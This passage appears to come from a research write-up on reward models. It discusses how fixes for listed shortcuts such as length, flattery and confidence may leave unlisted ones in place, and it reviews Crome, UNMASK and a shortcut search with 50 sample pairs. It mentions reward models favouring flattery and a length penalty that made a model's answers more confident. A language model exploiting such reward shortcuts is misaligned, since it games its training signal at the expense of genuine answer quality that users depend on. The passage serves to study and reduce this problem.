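Many methods for correcting reward models start from a list of suspected shortcuts. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), the designers name a feature such as length, group answers by that feature, and penalise the reward model during training if its score distribution differs between groups. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the final layer of a trained reward model to reduce the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features of style, including the number of characters and paragraphs.

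Repairing a listed shortcut will generally leave an unlisted one in place, unless both depend on the same internal features. For example, switching off a reward model's response to headings does not remove its bonus for precise-looking numbers. Retraining can even make a reward model rely more on an unlisted shortcut that usually accompanies the listed one. Similarly, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made a language model's answers more confident.

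Crome offers some evidence that a repair can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts nobody listed. Its developers tested it on 23 kinds of change that should not affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code, without training it on any of them. In the best case, it was more accurate than an earlier method on 21 of the 23. But its accuracy still fell by about 20 per cent on the altered answers, compared with about 22 per cent for the earlier method, so most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

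With Crome, the designers no longer need a list of shortcuts, but they rely on a language model to list the qualities that matter. If the language model includes "well organised", Crome will train the reward model to favour organised answers, whether or not the designers wanted this. If the language model leaves out a quality that matters, the reward model gets no extra training on it.

The alternative is to search for the missing shortcuts first. He and colleagues start with 50 pairs for each reward model. They keep a suspected shortcut only if the reward model contradicted a human preference on the pair where they suspected it and the shortcut also passed their rewriting test. Requiring a disagreement with people stops the method from treating every strong preference as a fault. But a shortcut that affects 1 per cent of comparisons has only about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a sample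 of 50 pairs. *UNMASK* needs no list of suspected shortcuts, but it can find only features that its search can express. In the section of RewardBench 2 on following precise instructions, it tested 95 candidates and confirmed none, which could mean either that there were no shortcuts or that the search couldn't describe them.

Developers could use the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected to test whether repairing a reward model for named features also helps with unnamed ones. They could repair a model for four of the five features, measure its skew and miscalibration on the fifth, and repeat this until each feature had been left out once. The human judgements already exist, so only the training would be new. If the repaired model conflicted with those judgements on the omitted feature as often as before, or more often, developers would know to expect the same from shortcuts they hadn't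 thought of.
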